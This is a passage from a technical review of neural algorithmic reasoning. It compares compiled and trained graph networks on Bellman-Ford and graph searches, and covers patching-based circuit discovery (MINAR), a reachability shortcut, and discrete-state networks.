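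Bellman-Ford needs a minimum, which a softmax average can approximate. Suppose the score for each neighbour is −10 times the length of the route through it. At the second step in the earlier graph, node b can be reached through s at a length of 5 or through a at a length of 3. Softmax then gives almost all the weight to a and about two billionths to s, so the average is practically a's vector. If the two lengths differed by only 0.1, the weights would be 73% and 27%, and the network would blend the two vectors. The network therefore needs large parameters to select one neighbour almost exactly, and the closer the lengths are, the larger the parameters must be.

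The smallest compiled network has about 500 parameters and stores four numbers at each node: its distance, whether the search has reached it, its predecessor and its own label. At each step, a node selects the neighbour that gives the shortest total route, out of those the search has reached, and stores the new distance and that neighbour's label. The program for breadth-first search is almost the same, but it stores no distances and selects the neighbour with the lowest label.

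Saldyt and Kambhampati changed the standard architecture to make this work more naturally. In the standard network, edge lengths affect the weights of the average but not the vectors being averaged, so there is no obvious place to add up distances. They added layers that bring edge lengths into the node vectors. They also added a table with one number for each pair of nodes, which makes a node keep its old state by default. The table has a fixed size, so a network with it can't run on larger graphs.

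The compiled weights prove that this type of network can represent the two algorithms it learns fairly well. They don't show whether it can represent depth-first search, which it fails to learn, because no weights were compiled for that algorithm.

### Learned networks beside compiled ones

Saldyt and Kambhampati trained the learned networks in at least 128 runs on the standard CLRS data, which has graphs of up to 16 nodes, and tested them on the benchmark's larger graphs. The table shows the average scores in per cent, with two control experiments that used altered hints in the middle column.

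| Algorithm | Usual hints | Altered hints | No hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8 | 92.9 (one neighbour at a time) | 98.7 |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6 | – | 90.1 |
| Depth-first search | 11.8 | 11.7 (fewer variables) | 16.5 |

The networks scored about 99% on all three algorithms for graphs of the sizes used in training. They fail at depth-first search only on larger graphs, where the best run with the usual hints scored 21%. Leaving out the hints raised the average score for every algorithm, but the averages with hints include some runs with other settings, which slightly lowered them for breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford.

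Saldyt and Kambhampati measured faithfulness by how well a network predicts the hints and how well its attention weights match those of the compiled network. Learned networks predicted the hints well only at the first steps. Their attention weights only slightly resembled the compiled ones at the start, and then moved further away. Both were true even for breadth-first search, where nearly all the answers were right. Across training runs, neither measure was strongly related to accuracy, so choosing the most accurate network would not reliably have given the most faithful one.

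Neither measure is conclusive by itself. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that a network might keep track of which nodes it has reached in a form its hint decoder can't read. Attention weights can also differ harmlessly, since a node with its final distance may attend to any neighbour as long as it keeps that distance. The compiled network is one of many exact solutions. A learned network that stored distances in several numbers, or multiplied them all by 7, could run Bellman-Ford with different internal values. The paper also sometimes treats accuracy below 100% as a sign of unfaithfulness, which confuses accuracy with faithfulness, the two things it sets out to compare. A rounding error can make a faithful procedure give a wrong answer, as with the 2023 network.

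Adding edge layers, which give the network a proper place to add up distances, raised the average score on Bellman-Ford from 86.6% to 90.7%, but the best score only from 92.2% to 92.7%. The layers should have helped a great deal if the learned networks were tracking distances step by step, so the best standard networks were evidently handling edge lengths in some other way. Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that the attention weights carry some of this information and that the decoder does some of the arithmetic, because the standard decoder also receives the edge lengths. If so, a network could score well even if its processor did not carry out the whole algorithm.

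They also trained networks as small as the compiled ones from 1,024 random starting points. On Bellman-Ford, the best network reached 59% with the standard architecture and 89% with the modified one. The compiled weights show that an exact solution exists at this size, so the remaining errors come from training.

When Saldyt and Kambhampati further trained compiled networks that began with the exact solution, average accuracy fell to about 81% and varied widely with the order of the training examples. The training loss depends on confidence as well as correctness, so it can be above zero even when a network makes no mistakes, and gradient descent will keep changing the weights. In a network that stores each variable in a single number, a small change can greatly reduce accuracy.

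### Does training favour parallel algorithms?

Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that the table's results arise because gradient descent is best at learning algorithms in NC, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in a depth that grows only as a fixed power of log n. With enough parallel processors, these problems can be solved very quickly. NC contains breadth-first search and shortest paths, but most researchers expect that it doesn't contain every problem solvable in polynomial time.

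Depth-first search, in the form that CLRS-30 uses, is a likely exception. Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, note that it counts as inherently sequential when a fixed order decides which neighbour to visit next. CLRS-30's tie-breaking rule sets such an order. Fast randomised parallel algorithms exist for the easier problem of finding any depth-first tree. The task is therefore sequential partly because the benchmark accepts only one answer.

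Saldyt and Kambhampati tested the altered hints in the table to rule out simpler explanations. Depth-first search has longer hint sequences than breadth-first search, so they lengthened the breadth-first hints by adding one neighbour at a time. Accuracy hardly changed. Depth-first search also has more variables to predict, so they cut its hints down to each node's predecessor and whether the search had visited the node, but this made no difference either.

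Both controls are weaker than they look. A network trained on the lengthened hints can still reach all the nodes in a few rounds and ignore the artificial order. The poor hint predictions suggest that networks do ignore hints. The shortened hints for depth-first search leave out the stack and the edge that the search is exploring. The network then has less to predict, but it still has to track the search's position, with less guidance.

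Engelmayer and colleagues avoided some of these problems by keeping the task the same and changing the algorithm behind the hints. For finding a number's place in a sorted list, they compared binary search with a method that checks every position at once. For sorting, they compared bubble sort with a version that compares many neighbouring pairs in the same round. For finding strongly connected components, they compared a sequential algorithm that uses depth-first search with a parallel one that runs breadth-first searches forwards and backwards from a node and keeps the nodes that both searches reach.

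With an ordinary message-passing network, the parallel algorithm raised the score from 80% to 100% on searching, from 35% to 52% on sorting and from 34% to 75% on components. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the sorting scores varied so much that the difference is weak evidence of an improvement. The other two improvements are large and appeared with all or nearly all of the four architectures tested.

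These results support a preference for parallel procedures, but they don't fit a hypothesis about NC, because all three tasks are in NC whichever algorithm supplies the hints. Binary search takes only about log n steps, yet networks learned it less well than the parallel method. Engelmayer and colleagues also found that accuracy was only loosely related to the share of a network's nodes doing useful work, which was their measure of how well an algorithm suits a GNN.

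NC also describes how circuit depth grows as inputs become arbitrarily large, while the benchmark's test graphs have 64 nodes. The version of Bellman-Ford that these networks learn isn't especially fast on parallel hardware, because it advances one edge per round and needs n − 1 rounds on a chain of n nodes. It finishes quickly on the benchmark because random graphs have short routes. Several networks of a type that had done well on the benchmark failed on Mohsenvand's road map, where routes were much longer, although shortest paths are in NC on any map. Depth-first search has to visit nodes one after another even on random graphs. The number of sequential steps needed on the actual training and test graphs would explain the scores in the table at least as well as the complexity class does.

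### Remembering the way back

Another possible reason for the failure is memory. Depth-first search has to remember its path in order to backtrack. Programs usually keep this path on a stack, a list from which they always remove the newest item first. Saldyt and Kambhampati mention that learning to represent a stack may be part of the difficulty.

Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković (2023), in *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning*, gave a GNN a stack. At each step, the network predicts whether to save the current vectors, return to the last saved ones or do neither. It learns this from hints that record what the algorithm does. They also rewrote most of the other hints to describe only the node the search is at, since CLRS-30's original hints list every node's predecessor, which makes a stack unnecessary. Finally, they built the answer during the run, recording the current node's predecessor at each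 step instead of decoding all the predecessors at the end.

The networks were trained on graphs of up to 32 nodes and tested on graphs of 96 nodes. The earlier setup of Ibarz and colleagues predicted 54% of predecessors correctly. A network with a separate stack for each node predicted 100% correctly in all three runs. A network with a single stack for the whole graph, which must compress all the nodes' information into one vector, predicted 73% correctly.

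Changes other than the stack also affected accuracy. With the new hints and the new way of collecting answers, a network with no stack that kept its node vectors from step to step still scored 79%. Returning to decoding the whole answer at the end reduced the single-stack network's score from 73% to 25%. That network's score also fell to 44% without teacher forcing, which sometimes replaces a network's predicted hints with the true ones during training. Saldyt and Kambhampati list default settings without teacher forcing. If they used the same settings for depth-first search, the lack of teacher forcing could explain part of the very low score on that task.

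Even with these changes, the network still runs depth-first search sequentially, visiting one node at a time and taking more steps on larger graphs. Jürß and colleagues therefore show that a GNN can learn an inherently sequential procedure well enough to run it on graphs three times larger than those in training, given the right memory and supervision. Their scores also provide more information about the steps than usual, because the final answer consists of predictions made along the way. To produce it, the network has to name each node and its predecessor at some step.

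Saldyt and Kambhampati offer another partial explanation, the scalar bottleneck. Classical algorithms store each important quantity in a single number, but trained networks tend to spread information over many numbers, so training may rarely find the compact solution. This fits the trouble very small networks had with Bellman-Ford. As they acknowledge, it doesn't explain why depth-first search is so much harder than breadth-first search, since the compiled version of breadth-first search also relies on single numbers.

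### Compiled transformers

Researchers compiled programs for transformers before Saldyt and Kambhampati did it for GNNs. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. One operation selects which positions each position should attend to, another averages the values at those positions, and the rest work on each position separately. The length of the longest chain of operations in a RASP program gives an upper bound on the number of layers a transformer needs for the task.

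When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, the best networks were 96% to 100% accurate, but their attention patterns often differed from the program's. For example, a network that reversed its input fetched letters from the opposite end as the program did, but found the input's length differently. On three of the tasks, they also trained networks to reproduce the program's attention patterns, and these networks succeeded while scoring above 99% on the task itself. Transformers can evidently learn intermediate steps from supervision, at least when it applies directly to the attention weights and the programs are short.

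RASP does not produce weights. *Tracr* (2023) added a compiler that does, so that interpretability researchers can check their tools on networks whose algorithms they already know. However, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero, so a tool that works on them may fail on an ordinary network. They instead trained a more realistic set of 86 transformers to carry out known algorithms.

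In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) added loops, which their compiler implements by applying the same layer repeatedly. They used ALTA to study parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. One of their programs moves along the string, one position per layer, and flips a stored bit whenever it reaches a 1. It works on strings of any length if there are enough layers. Another program counts all the 1s in a single layer and then looks up whether that count is odd.

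Ordinary transformers trained on strings of up to 20 bits could often handle strings of 21 to 40 bits, but not strings with more 1s than they had seen in training. The counting program would behave the same way if its lookup table ended at 20. It could process a 30-bit string with twelve 1s, but it would have no entry for one with twenty-five. This evidence comes from the pattern of errors rather than from inspecting the weights, and it is persuasive because the step-by-step program would have no reason to fail on exactly those strings.

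The step-by-step program is simpler in that it needs only 7 rules once Shaw and colleagues remove everything the training data doesn't require, while the counting program needs 31. But the step-by-step program takes many more layers. They conclude that, in this case, training produced behaviour closer to the program with the fewest layers. Saldyt and Kambhampati cite the result to support their hypothesis, arguing that counting is in NC and the step-by-step program isn't. But NC classifies problems, so it can't distinguish between two programs that both solve parity, which is an easy problem for parallel circuits.

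A preference for procedures with few sequential steps accounts for this result without reference to NC. It also fits the sorting network's early answers and the four-round network of Xu and colleagues, which found routes too long for four rounds of Bellman-Ford. This tendency has been seen in only a handful of experiments, and supervision can overcome it. When Shaw and colleagues trained part of a transformer on the intermediate states of the step-by-step program, with positions described relative to each other, it learned parity for all the lengths they tested.

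The same experiments show that even perfect hints leave a rule undetermined if no training input uses it. When the hints came from the counting program, the network still failed on strings with more than twenty 1s, because no training example had used the table entries for those counts.

### When another route is an error

A network that departs from the textbook steps may be making a mistake or using a different algorithm. In the experiments of Weiss and colleagues, the RASP program for sorting needed two layers, yet transformers with one layer sorted equally well. Their attention was spread almost evenly over the input. They had apparently learned to count how often each symbol occurred and write out the symbols in order, which is bucket sort. Bucket sort is correct for every list made of symbols it has a bucket for, but unlike a program based on comparisons, it would fail on a symbol that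 was missing from the training data.

The parity networks are a less favourable case. Counting the ones and checking whether the count is odd works for strings of any length, but these networks use a table that ends at 20, so their method is correct only for some strings. That is enough for someone who needs parity only for strings of up to 20 bits. But NAR was originally meant to carry an algorithm's guarantees over to new inputs, and for that purpose the missing entries are an error.

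If the CLRS sorting network always pointed each number to the next lower value in the list, it would sort lists of any length correctly and in far fewer rounds than insertion sort. For NAR's purpose, it would be at least as useful as a network that followed the hints. But it would not be running insertion sort, which matters to anyone using the hints to explain what it does.

Mistakes on longer lists would not show that the network's method was wrong, because any method that sorts by comparisons, including insertion sort, needs finer comparisons on longer lists. It has to compare each number with its neighbour in the final order, and those neighbours get closer together as the list grows. Among 16 random numbers between 0 and 1, the closest two differ by 0.004 on average, and among 64 they differ by 0.00024.

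To claim that the network runs another algorithm, researchers have to name that algorithm and check the network's states against it, as well as show that the network isn't running insertion sort. If the sorting network uses the direct method, which compares all pairs at once, the step at which a list first comes out sorted should depend on how close its numbers are to each other, not on how scrambled the list was at the start. Existing tools could test this. If badly scrambled lists took more steps, the network would more likely be moving numbers into place gradually, several at a time.

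## Removing and isolating parts of a trained network

A recorded state can match the algorithm's state without affecting the network's answer. For example, a GNN might store b's distance in one of its numbers but compute its output from the others. One can test this by changing that number during a run and checking whether the output changes. He and colleagues used methods developed for language models to estimate the effects of such changes for every connection in a trained GNN. They wanted to find a small set of connections that carries out the network's computation.

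### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of a network's internal values in one run with values from a run on another input. The earlier graph has edges of length 2 between s and a, 5 between s and b, and 1 between a and b. A second graph is the same except that the edge between s and a has length 3. An experimenter can run the network on the second graph and save a's vector after one round, then run it on the first graph and overwrite a's vector with the saved one after the same round, before letting it finish. If the network is running Bellman-Ford, its output for b should change from 3 to 4, because the route through a now has length 3 + 1.

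Researchers usually call one input clean and the other corrupted. The corrupted input differs from the clean one in whatever they want to trace. If a component E has the value e_corr in the corrupted run, the size of its effect is

| L(x_clean, with E set to e_corr) − L(x_clean) |,

where L is a number computed from the output, such as an error.

The copying can also go the other way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that putting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a logic gate receives two 1s in the clean run and two 0s in the corrupted run. If it is an AND gate, corrupting either 1 changes the output, but restoring only one has no effect.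 If it is an OR gate, restoring one is enough, but corrupting only one has no effect. A minimum over two equally short routes behaves like the OR gate, because lengthening one route leaves the minimum unchanged, so a search for necessary components would miss both routes.

Patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Swapping "The Colosseum is in" for "The Louvre is in" traces how a language model handles the landmark, but not how it recognises that the sentence is in English. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search by working back from the output and deleting every connection that had little effect on it. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they kept 68 of 32,000 connections for the task of completing a year with a larger number, and earlier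 researchers had found all 68 by hand. However, the results depended heavily on the corrupted inputs. On two transformers compiled with Tracr, where the correct subnetwork is known, the method did poorly when it replaced values with those from corrupted inputs, but found the exact subnetwork when it replaced them with zeros.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from derivatives:

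effect of E ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

with the derivative taken at the clean value. Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted values, and one backward pass supplies all the derivatives.

The estimate is exact if L changes linearly between the two values, but taking a minimum often makes the change nonlinear. In the graph above, b's distance is the smaller of 5 and d(a) + 1. Raising d(a) from 2 to 100 increases b's distance by only 2, because the direct route becomes the shorter one, but the derivative is 1 and the estimate is 98. Reducing the length of the direct route from 5 to 0 reduces b's distance by 3, but the estimate is 0 because the route through a was shorter before the change, which makes the derivative 0.

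Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and true effects in a small transformer. The correlation was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and the estimates were typically about twice the true effects. But ranking connections by these estimates recovered known subnetworks better overall than Conmy and colleagues' slower method. Rough estimates can evidently be good enough for choosing which connections to test directly.

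*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Zhang and Wang write the error as ½ δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder, where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives of L with respect to the activation. Adding this term in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% in a language model with 8 billion parameters. But their analysis assumes a smooth function, and a minimum is piecewise linear. Both second derivatives in the example are zero, so applying the correction once would leave the estimates of 98 and 0 unchanged.

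Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over many points between the two values. As d(a) rises from 2 to 100, the derivative is 1 up to d(a) = 4 and 0 after that. Multiplying the average by 98 gives the correct answer of 2 if the points are close enough together.

### MINAR

He and colleagues' method, MINAR, adapts attribution patching to GNNs. Each neuron in a GNN has a separate activation at every node of the input graph, so each connection gets many scores on a single input. MINAR averages them into one:

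score(i,j) = | average over graphs and nodes v of (z′ᵢ(v) − zᵢ(v)) · ∂L/∂ψⱼ |.

Here zᵢ(v) and z′ᵢ(v) are the clean and corrupted activations of neuron i at node v, and ψⱼ is the neuron that the connection leads to. L measures the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and corrupted graphs. Because the absolute value comes last, a connection that raises L at some nodes and lowers it equally at others would score close to zero. MINAR can also use integrated gradients, which He and colleagues compute with 20 steps.

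A corrupted graph keeps the nodes and edges of the clean one, so every activation has a counterpart. For shortest paths, He and colleagues set all edge lengths to 0 and swap the starting values, so that the source holds 1,000, which stands for infinity, and every other node holds 0.

To build a subnetwork, MINAR takes the connection with the highest score and adds the path from input to output that contains it and has the highest total score. It repeats this with the highest-scoring connection not yet included until it has added K paths. Earlier methods picked connections one by one and could leave some that led nowhere. Adding whole paths means the subnetwork can always run on its own, though a path may include connections with low scores.

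### Ten connections for two steps of Bellman-Ford

He and colleagues used the training setup of Nerem and colleagues, including its sparsity penalty. Their network has 18,240 connections and uses two rounds for two steps of Bellman-Ford. They trained it on graphs of at most six nodes and tested it on 300 graphs of up to 200 nodes, including cycles, trees, complete graphs and random graphs.

MINAR found a subnetwork of ten connections that is sufficient on the test graphs. With all other connections removed, the test loss was 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. With only these ten removed, the network failed, and its loss rose to about 21,871.

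The loss of 21,871 exaggerates the damage. The loss sums |1 − true distance / output| over nodes, so an output that is far too large adds at most 1, while an output near zero can add thousands. For a true distance of 5, an output of 1,000 adds 0.995 and an output of 0.001 adds 4,999. The high total suggests that the damaged network returned values near zero for some nodes.

Nerem and colleagues' theorem predicts the same number of connections, ten, for a network of this shape. In each round, two connections bring a neighbour's distance and the edge length into one neuron, and three more carry the sum through the minimum to the round's output. So few connections leave little to determine except the scale of the numbers. Four more training runs produced subnetworks that worked the same way but used different neurons.

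Much of this success comes from the training. Ranking connections by the size of their weights, without patching, finds the same ten, because the penalty has shrunk nearly all the others. Only the ranking by the derivative of L with respect to each weight missed these ten, and it needed twelve connections. Nerem and colleagues found that the penalty also makes such networks more accurate. The Bellman-Ford case is therefore a good check that MINAR finds a subnetwork whose form is known in advance, but a weak test of whether it could find one in an ordinary network.

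### Pruning after the network generalises

The full network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), but the final ten connections didn't work on their own until about epoch 3,000. Subnetworks extracted along the way got smaller while their accuracy hardly changed:

| Epoch | Connections | Test loss of the subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
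| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| Final | 10 | 0.0545 |

He and colleagues relate this to grokking, in which a network becomes accurate on new inputs long after it has fitted its training data. Their network generalised almost as soon as it fitted the training data, and only the simplification came late. In some studies of grokking, later training removes connections used to memorise examples or apply rules that don't generalise. He and colleagues argue that the extra connections here were part of the working method. The final ten connections failed on their own at epoch 1,000, which supports this because they evidently depended on others at that stage. Some of the 63 others may not have been needed, however, because MINAR adds whole paths and doesn't guarantee the smallest subnetwork.

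A variant of the experiment gives a closer view of what the extra connections did. In the main experiment each node counts as its own neighbour, so the architecture's minimum includes the node's old value. In the variant it doesn't, and the network has to compare the old value y with the best route through a neighbour, x. It learned to do so with the gate that people use when they compile a minimum by hand:

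min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y).

The trained version of the last term is 0.962 · ReLU(0.5905x − 0.6102y). The network stores this value separately and uses it as a correction in the next round. Because the two inner weights differ slightly, the correction starts only when x is about 3% larger than y. The final subnetwork had 17 connections and took about 18,000 epochs to appear. At epoch 10,000 it had 20, and the three extra connections were part of this same comparison between x and y.

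This evidence comes from reading the weights, which patching made practical by reducing 18,240 connections to a handful.

### Reachability read off the distance

He and colleagues then trained a network on two tasks at once, shortest paths and breadth-first search. For breadth-first search, the network had to decide whether the source can reach each node, again within two steps. Each node received an additional input, 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere. A network running breadth-first search would spread this mark from node to node and ignore the edge lengths.

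The trained network classified the test nodes with an accuracy of 1.00. MINAR found a subnetwork of 11 connections out of 18,432 that was almost identical to the one for Bellman-Ford. On its own it had a loss of 0.0499 on distances and was right about reachability for 98.3% of nodes, so other connections still helped with a few. The weights show how it decided:

output = −0.2927h + 2.6463.

Here h is the neuron that represents the shortest distance, and a positive output means "reachable". The network checks whether this distance is small instead of spreading the mark. When He and colleagues removed the subnetwork, accuracy fell to 82.0%, the share of test nodes that are reachable. The formula explains this result, because without h only the positive constant remains, so the network labels every node reachable.

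The output changes sign at h = 2.6463 / 0.2927, or about 9.04. Suppose that h is on the same scale as the edge lengths. In the graph with nodes s, a and b, the distances of 0, 2 and 3 give outputs of 2.65, 2.06 and 1.77, so the network correctly calls all three nodes reachable. An unreachable node, with a distance of about 1,000, gives about −290. Now multiply every edge length by 10, which can't affect reachability. The distances become 0, 20 and 30, the outputs become 2.65, −3.21 and −6.13, and the network should wrongly call a and b unreachable. (If h is a multiple of the distance, the same thing happens at some other length.)

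The test set contained graphs much larger than those in training, but the number of nodes hardly affects this shortcut. The network uses only routes of up to two edges, so none of the distances it handles can exceed twice the longest edge. In complete graphs and dense random graphs, adding nodes also adds alternative two-edge routes, so the shortest one tends to get shorter and move away from the cut-off.

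The obvious way to expose the shortcut is to use longer edges. Another is to split the two source markers, putting the starting distance of 0 on one node and the reachability mark on another. Breadth-first search would start from the marked node, while this network should follow the distance.

Working out reachability from distance would give the right answer for every graph the input format allows if the cut-off were just below 1,000. But the edges in the main group of training paths add up to at most 9, so any cut-off between 9 and 1,000 separates reachable from unreachable nodes in those paths. Nothing in them favoured a higher cut-off, and if the assumption about scale holds, the cut-off ended up barely above the longest distance.

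### One network for seven tasks

For a harder case, He and colleagues used tasks from *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023). This benchmark adapts graph tasks from CLRS-30 so that messages travel only along the edges of the input graph, which saves enough memory to test on graphs of 1,600 nodes. It also varies the kind of graph. Minder and colleagues trained a pointer graph network that predicted 98.9% of breadth-first predecessors correctly on random graphs of 1,600 nodes, but only 40.3% on planar graphs of the same size, which can be drawn without crossing edges. Even where accuracy per node was nearly perfect, almost none of the larger graphs were entirely correct.

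He and colleagues trained one processor on four of the benchmark's tasks and three others from CLRS-30. Its accuracy, in per cent, was uneven:

| Task | 16 nodes | 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Depth-first search | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 93.4 | 81.5 |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.8 | 82.6 |
| Prim's minimum spanning tree | 81.2 | 48.2 |
| Articulation points | 94.6 | 97.4 |
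| Bridges | 78.7 | 88.2 |

A minimum spanning tree is the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all nodes, and a bridge is an edge whose removal splits the graph. The two tasks on which accuracy rose may be easier on larger graphs. If a node has only one edge, that edge is a bridge. In random graphs of the density used here, roughly 18% of nodes have a single edge in 16-node graphs, but only about 5% do in 80-node graphs. Answering "no" everywhere would therefore be right more often on the larger graphs.

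To judge the subnetworks, He and colleagues used two measures from *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explanations of GNNs. For a subnetwork C,

Fid⁺(C) = 1 − share of nodes whose prediction stays the same when C is removed,

Fid⁻(C) = 1 − share of nodes whose prediction stays the same when only C is kept.

A necessary subnetwork has a Fid⁺ near 1, and a sufficient one has a Fid⁻ near 0. He and colleagues print "≠" where *GraphFramEx* has "=", which would reverse both measures, but they interpret their plots in the correct direction. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of Fid⁺ and 1 − Fid⁻. For example, if removing C changed 90% of predictions and keeping only C changed 20%, the score would be 0.85.

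The processor has 99,712 connections and is less sparse than the Bellman-Ford networks. On most of its tasks, the three gradient-based rankings found better subnetworks than weight size did, so MINAR's scores improve on weight size when sparse training hasn't already selected the connections. Weight size also gives the same ranking for every task, so it can't distinguish between tasks. But ranking by the derivative with respect to each weight, which had missed the ten connections, often did better than attribution patching.

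The way the inputs were corrupted limits what some of these results show. He and colleagues set all input features to zero, including node positions, source marks and edge lengths where a task has them. For articulation points and bridges, this removes only the positions, but the right answers depend entirely on the graph's structure. The clean and corrupted inputs have the same right answer, so the scores measure the network's response to positions and could miss the parts that detect whether removing a node or edge splits the graph. They mention changing the structure as an alternative.

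They also measured how much the subnetworks for different tasks overlap, dividing the total absolute weight of the connections two subnetworks share by the total for all connections in either one. When each subnetwork was less than 1% of the processor, those for Dijkstra's algorithm, Bellman-Ford and Prim's algorithm overlapped strongly. So did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. The usual algorithms for finding articulation points and bridges rely on depth-first search.

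He and colleagues suggest that this reuse could explain why training on related tasks together sometimes helps. Shared inputs could produce some of the overlap, since the three tasks in the first group all use edge lengths and had exactly the same features removed. The overlap between depth-first search and the other two is harder to explain this way, because only depth-first search has a source mark. But a shared connection may do something general, such as reading node positions, so overlap alone doesn't show that the network runs a depth-first search to find bridges.

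### From a subnetwork to an algorithm

He and colleagues call their subnetworks faithful, meaning that they reproduce the full network's outputs. A subnetwork can be faithful in this sense without following the reference algorithm's steps. On 16-node graphs, the seven-task network gets 29% of the predecessors in depth-first search wrong, and a perfectly faithful subnetwork would make the same mistakes.

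When a subnetwork passes both tests, we know where the computation happens but not how it works. He and colleagues could explain how it works for Bellman-Ford and reachability because there were only ten or eleven connections to examine. The seven-task subnetworks have hundreds, and the processor applies the same connections at every step, so listing them doesn't show what each one does or when.

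Removing a set of connections together shows only that the network needs at least one of them. Testing them one at a time can also mislead. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a small Boolean circuit, part of which computes x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁. This equals x₂ because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Deleting either copy alone breaks the result, so each looks necessary, but deleting both leaves it correct. A network may also contain several sufficient subnetworks. Nerem and colleagues' theorem at least rules out a sufficient subnetwork smaller than the ten Bellman-Ford connections.

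Both tests also cover only the inputs that researchers try. Hadad and colleagues found that subnetworks of image classifiers that matched the full network on sampled inputs could stop matching it after tiny changes to those inputs. They therefore run a verification program on the network and subnetwork together to prove that their outputs stay within a chosen distance of each other for every input in a continuous region.

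That guarantee would not have exposed the reachability shortcut, because the network and its subnetwork share the shortcut and can give the same wrong answer. A verifier would have to check the network against the task itself. On a graph with a single edge, for example, it could try to prove that the network counts the far node as reachable for every edge length up to 100. If h equals the distance, the proof would fail at any length above about 9.04.

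## Networks restricted to discrete states

The reachability shortcut that He and colleagues found compared a stored distance with a cut-off. If each node could have stored only one of two symbols, "reached" or "not reached", the network would have had no distance to compare. Several recent networks impose this kind of restriction by replacing each vector with one of a few permitted states after every step. The next step then starts from those states.

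### Drift and rounding

Discrete states also keep small errors from building up. Mohsenvand measured this build-up in networks that perform depth-first search and pass real numbers from step to step. The margin, which is the score of the correct predecessor minus that of the highest-scoring alternative, is negative when the network gives a wrong answer. It was about 15 at the depths that occur in training, but between −0.6 and 4.4 deeper in the search tree. A version that passed on only bits had a margin of 10.0 near the start of the search and 9.1 at depth 63. That version lost accuracy on graphs of 128 nodes, while a version that only compared node positions, instead of reading them as numbers, made no mistakes on those graphs.

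In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two options more directly. Their inputs are graphs of small calculations. Each node either has a given number or adds, subtracts or multiplies its parents' numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 23. If the parents hold 22 and 8, for example, their product is 176 and the node's value is 15. A transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, and training rewards it at step t for correct values at all nodes that can be computed within t steps. One version passes its vectors to the next step unchanged. The other picks the most likely of the 23 values at each node and starts the next step from a fresh vector that stands for that value.

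Both versions were trained on graphs of at most 32 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 128. The share of graphs that the continuous version fully solved fell slowly as the graphs grew, and the discrete version did much better. Both had the same step-by-step supervision, so rounding is the likely cause of the difference, though each result comes from the best model in a search over settings.

Rounding removes any error too small to change the chosen symbol, just as the correcting units did for the decaying AND gates. A larger error becomes harder to notice, because the next step starts from a valid but wrong symbol. If each of 1,000 updates has a 0.1% chance of producing a wrong symbol, only about 37% of runs finish without a mistake. Altabaa and colleagues therefore deliberately corrupted some values during training. The network learned to recompute them, and its results became nearly perfect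 at every size tested. They also examined a trained network and found that it still adds by combining waves of different frequencies, so its states are discrete only between steps.

### States for nodes, separate storage for numbers

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, built a graph neural network restricted to discrete states for graph algorithms. Yandex Research's *Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning* explains it using breadth-first search. The algorithm needs two node states, discovered and not discovered, and two edge states, which record whether an edge points to a node's predecessor. At the start, only the source node is discovered.

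In each attention head, a node receives a message only from the neighbour with the highest attention score. An ordinary softmax average would include all the neighbours and become less selective as their number grew. If the right neighbour's score is 5 higher than every other neighbour's, softmax gives it 91% of the weight among 16 neighbours but only 8% among 1,600. Taking only the top score selects the right neighbour in both cases.

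Reducing edge lengths to a few states would lose information, so the network stores numbers separately from the states. It uses them only to choose between neighbours whose states make them equally important. In breadth-first search, for instance, an undiscovered node takes its message from the discovered neighbour with the smallest index.

A separate module changes the stored numbers. Depending on the states, it can keep a number, add 1 to it, or push it elsewhere to be added there. In the graph with nodes s, a and b, it could push a's distance of 2 onto the edge of length 1 between a and b, so that the edge holds 3. At the next step, it could push that 3 into b while b drops its old value of 5. The module adds exactly, and the network only has to learn when to use it.

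The hints supply the correct state at every step as a training target, and each training step begins from the algorithm's true state. The network gets no direct supervision on which neighbour to select or which operation to apply to the numbers. These choices begin as soft mixtures and become nearly all-or-nothing as training proceeds. Training for one task takes less than an hour on a single A100 processor.

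Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their networks on SALSA-CLRS graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 1,600. The table shows percentage scores at 1,600 nodes, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Pointer graph network: nodes | Pointer graph network: whole graphs | Discrete network: whole graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Depth-first search | 23.1 | 0.0 | 100 |
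| Shortest paths | 84.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Prim's minimum spanning tree | 66.8 | 0.0 | 100 |
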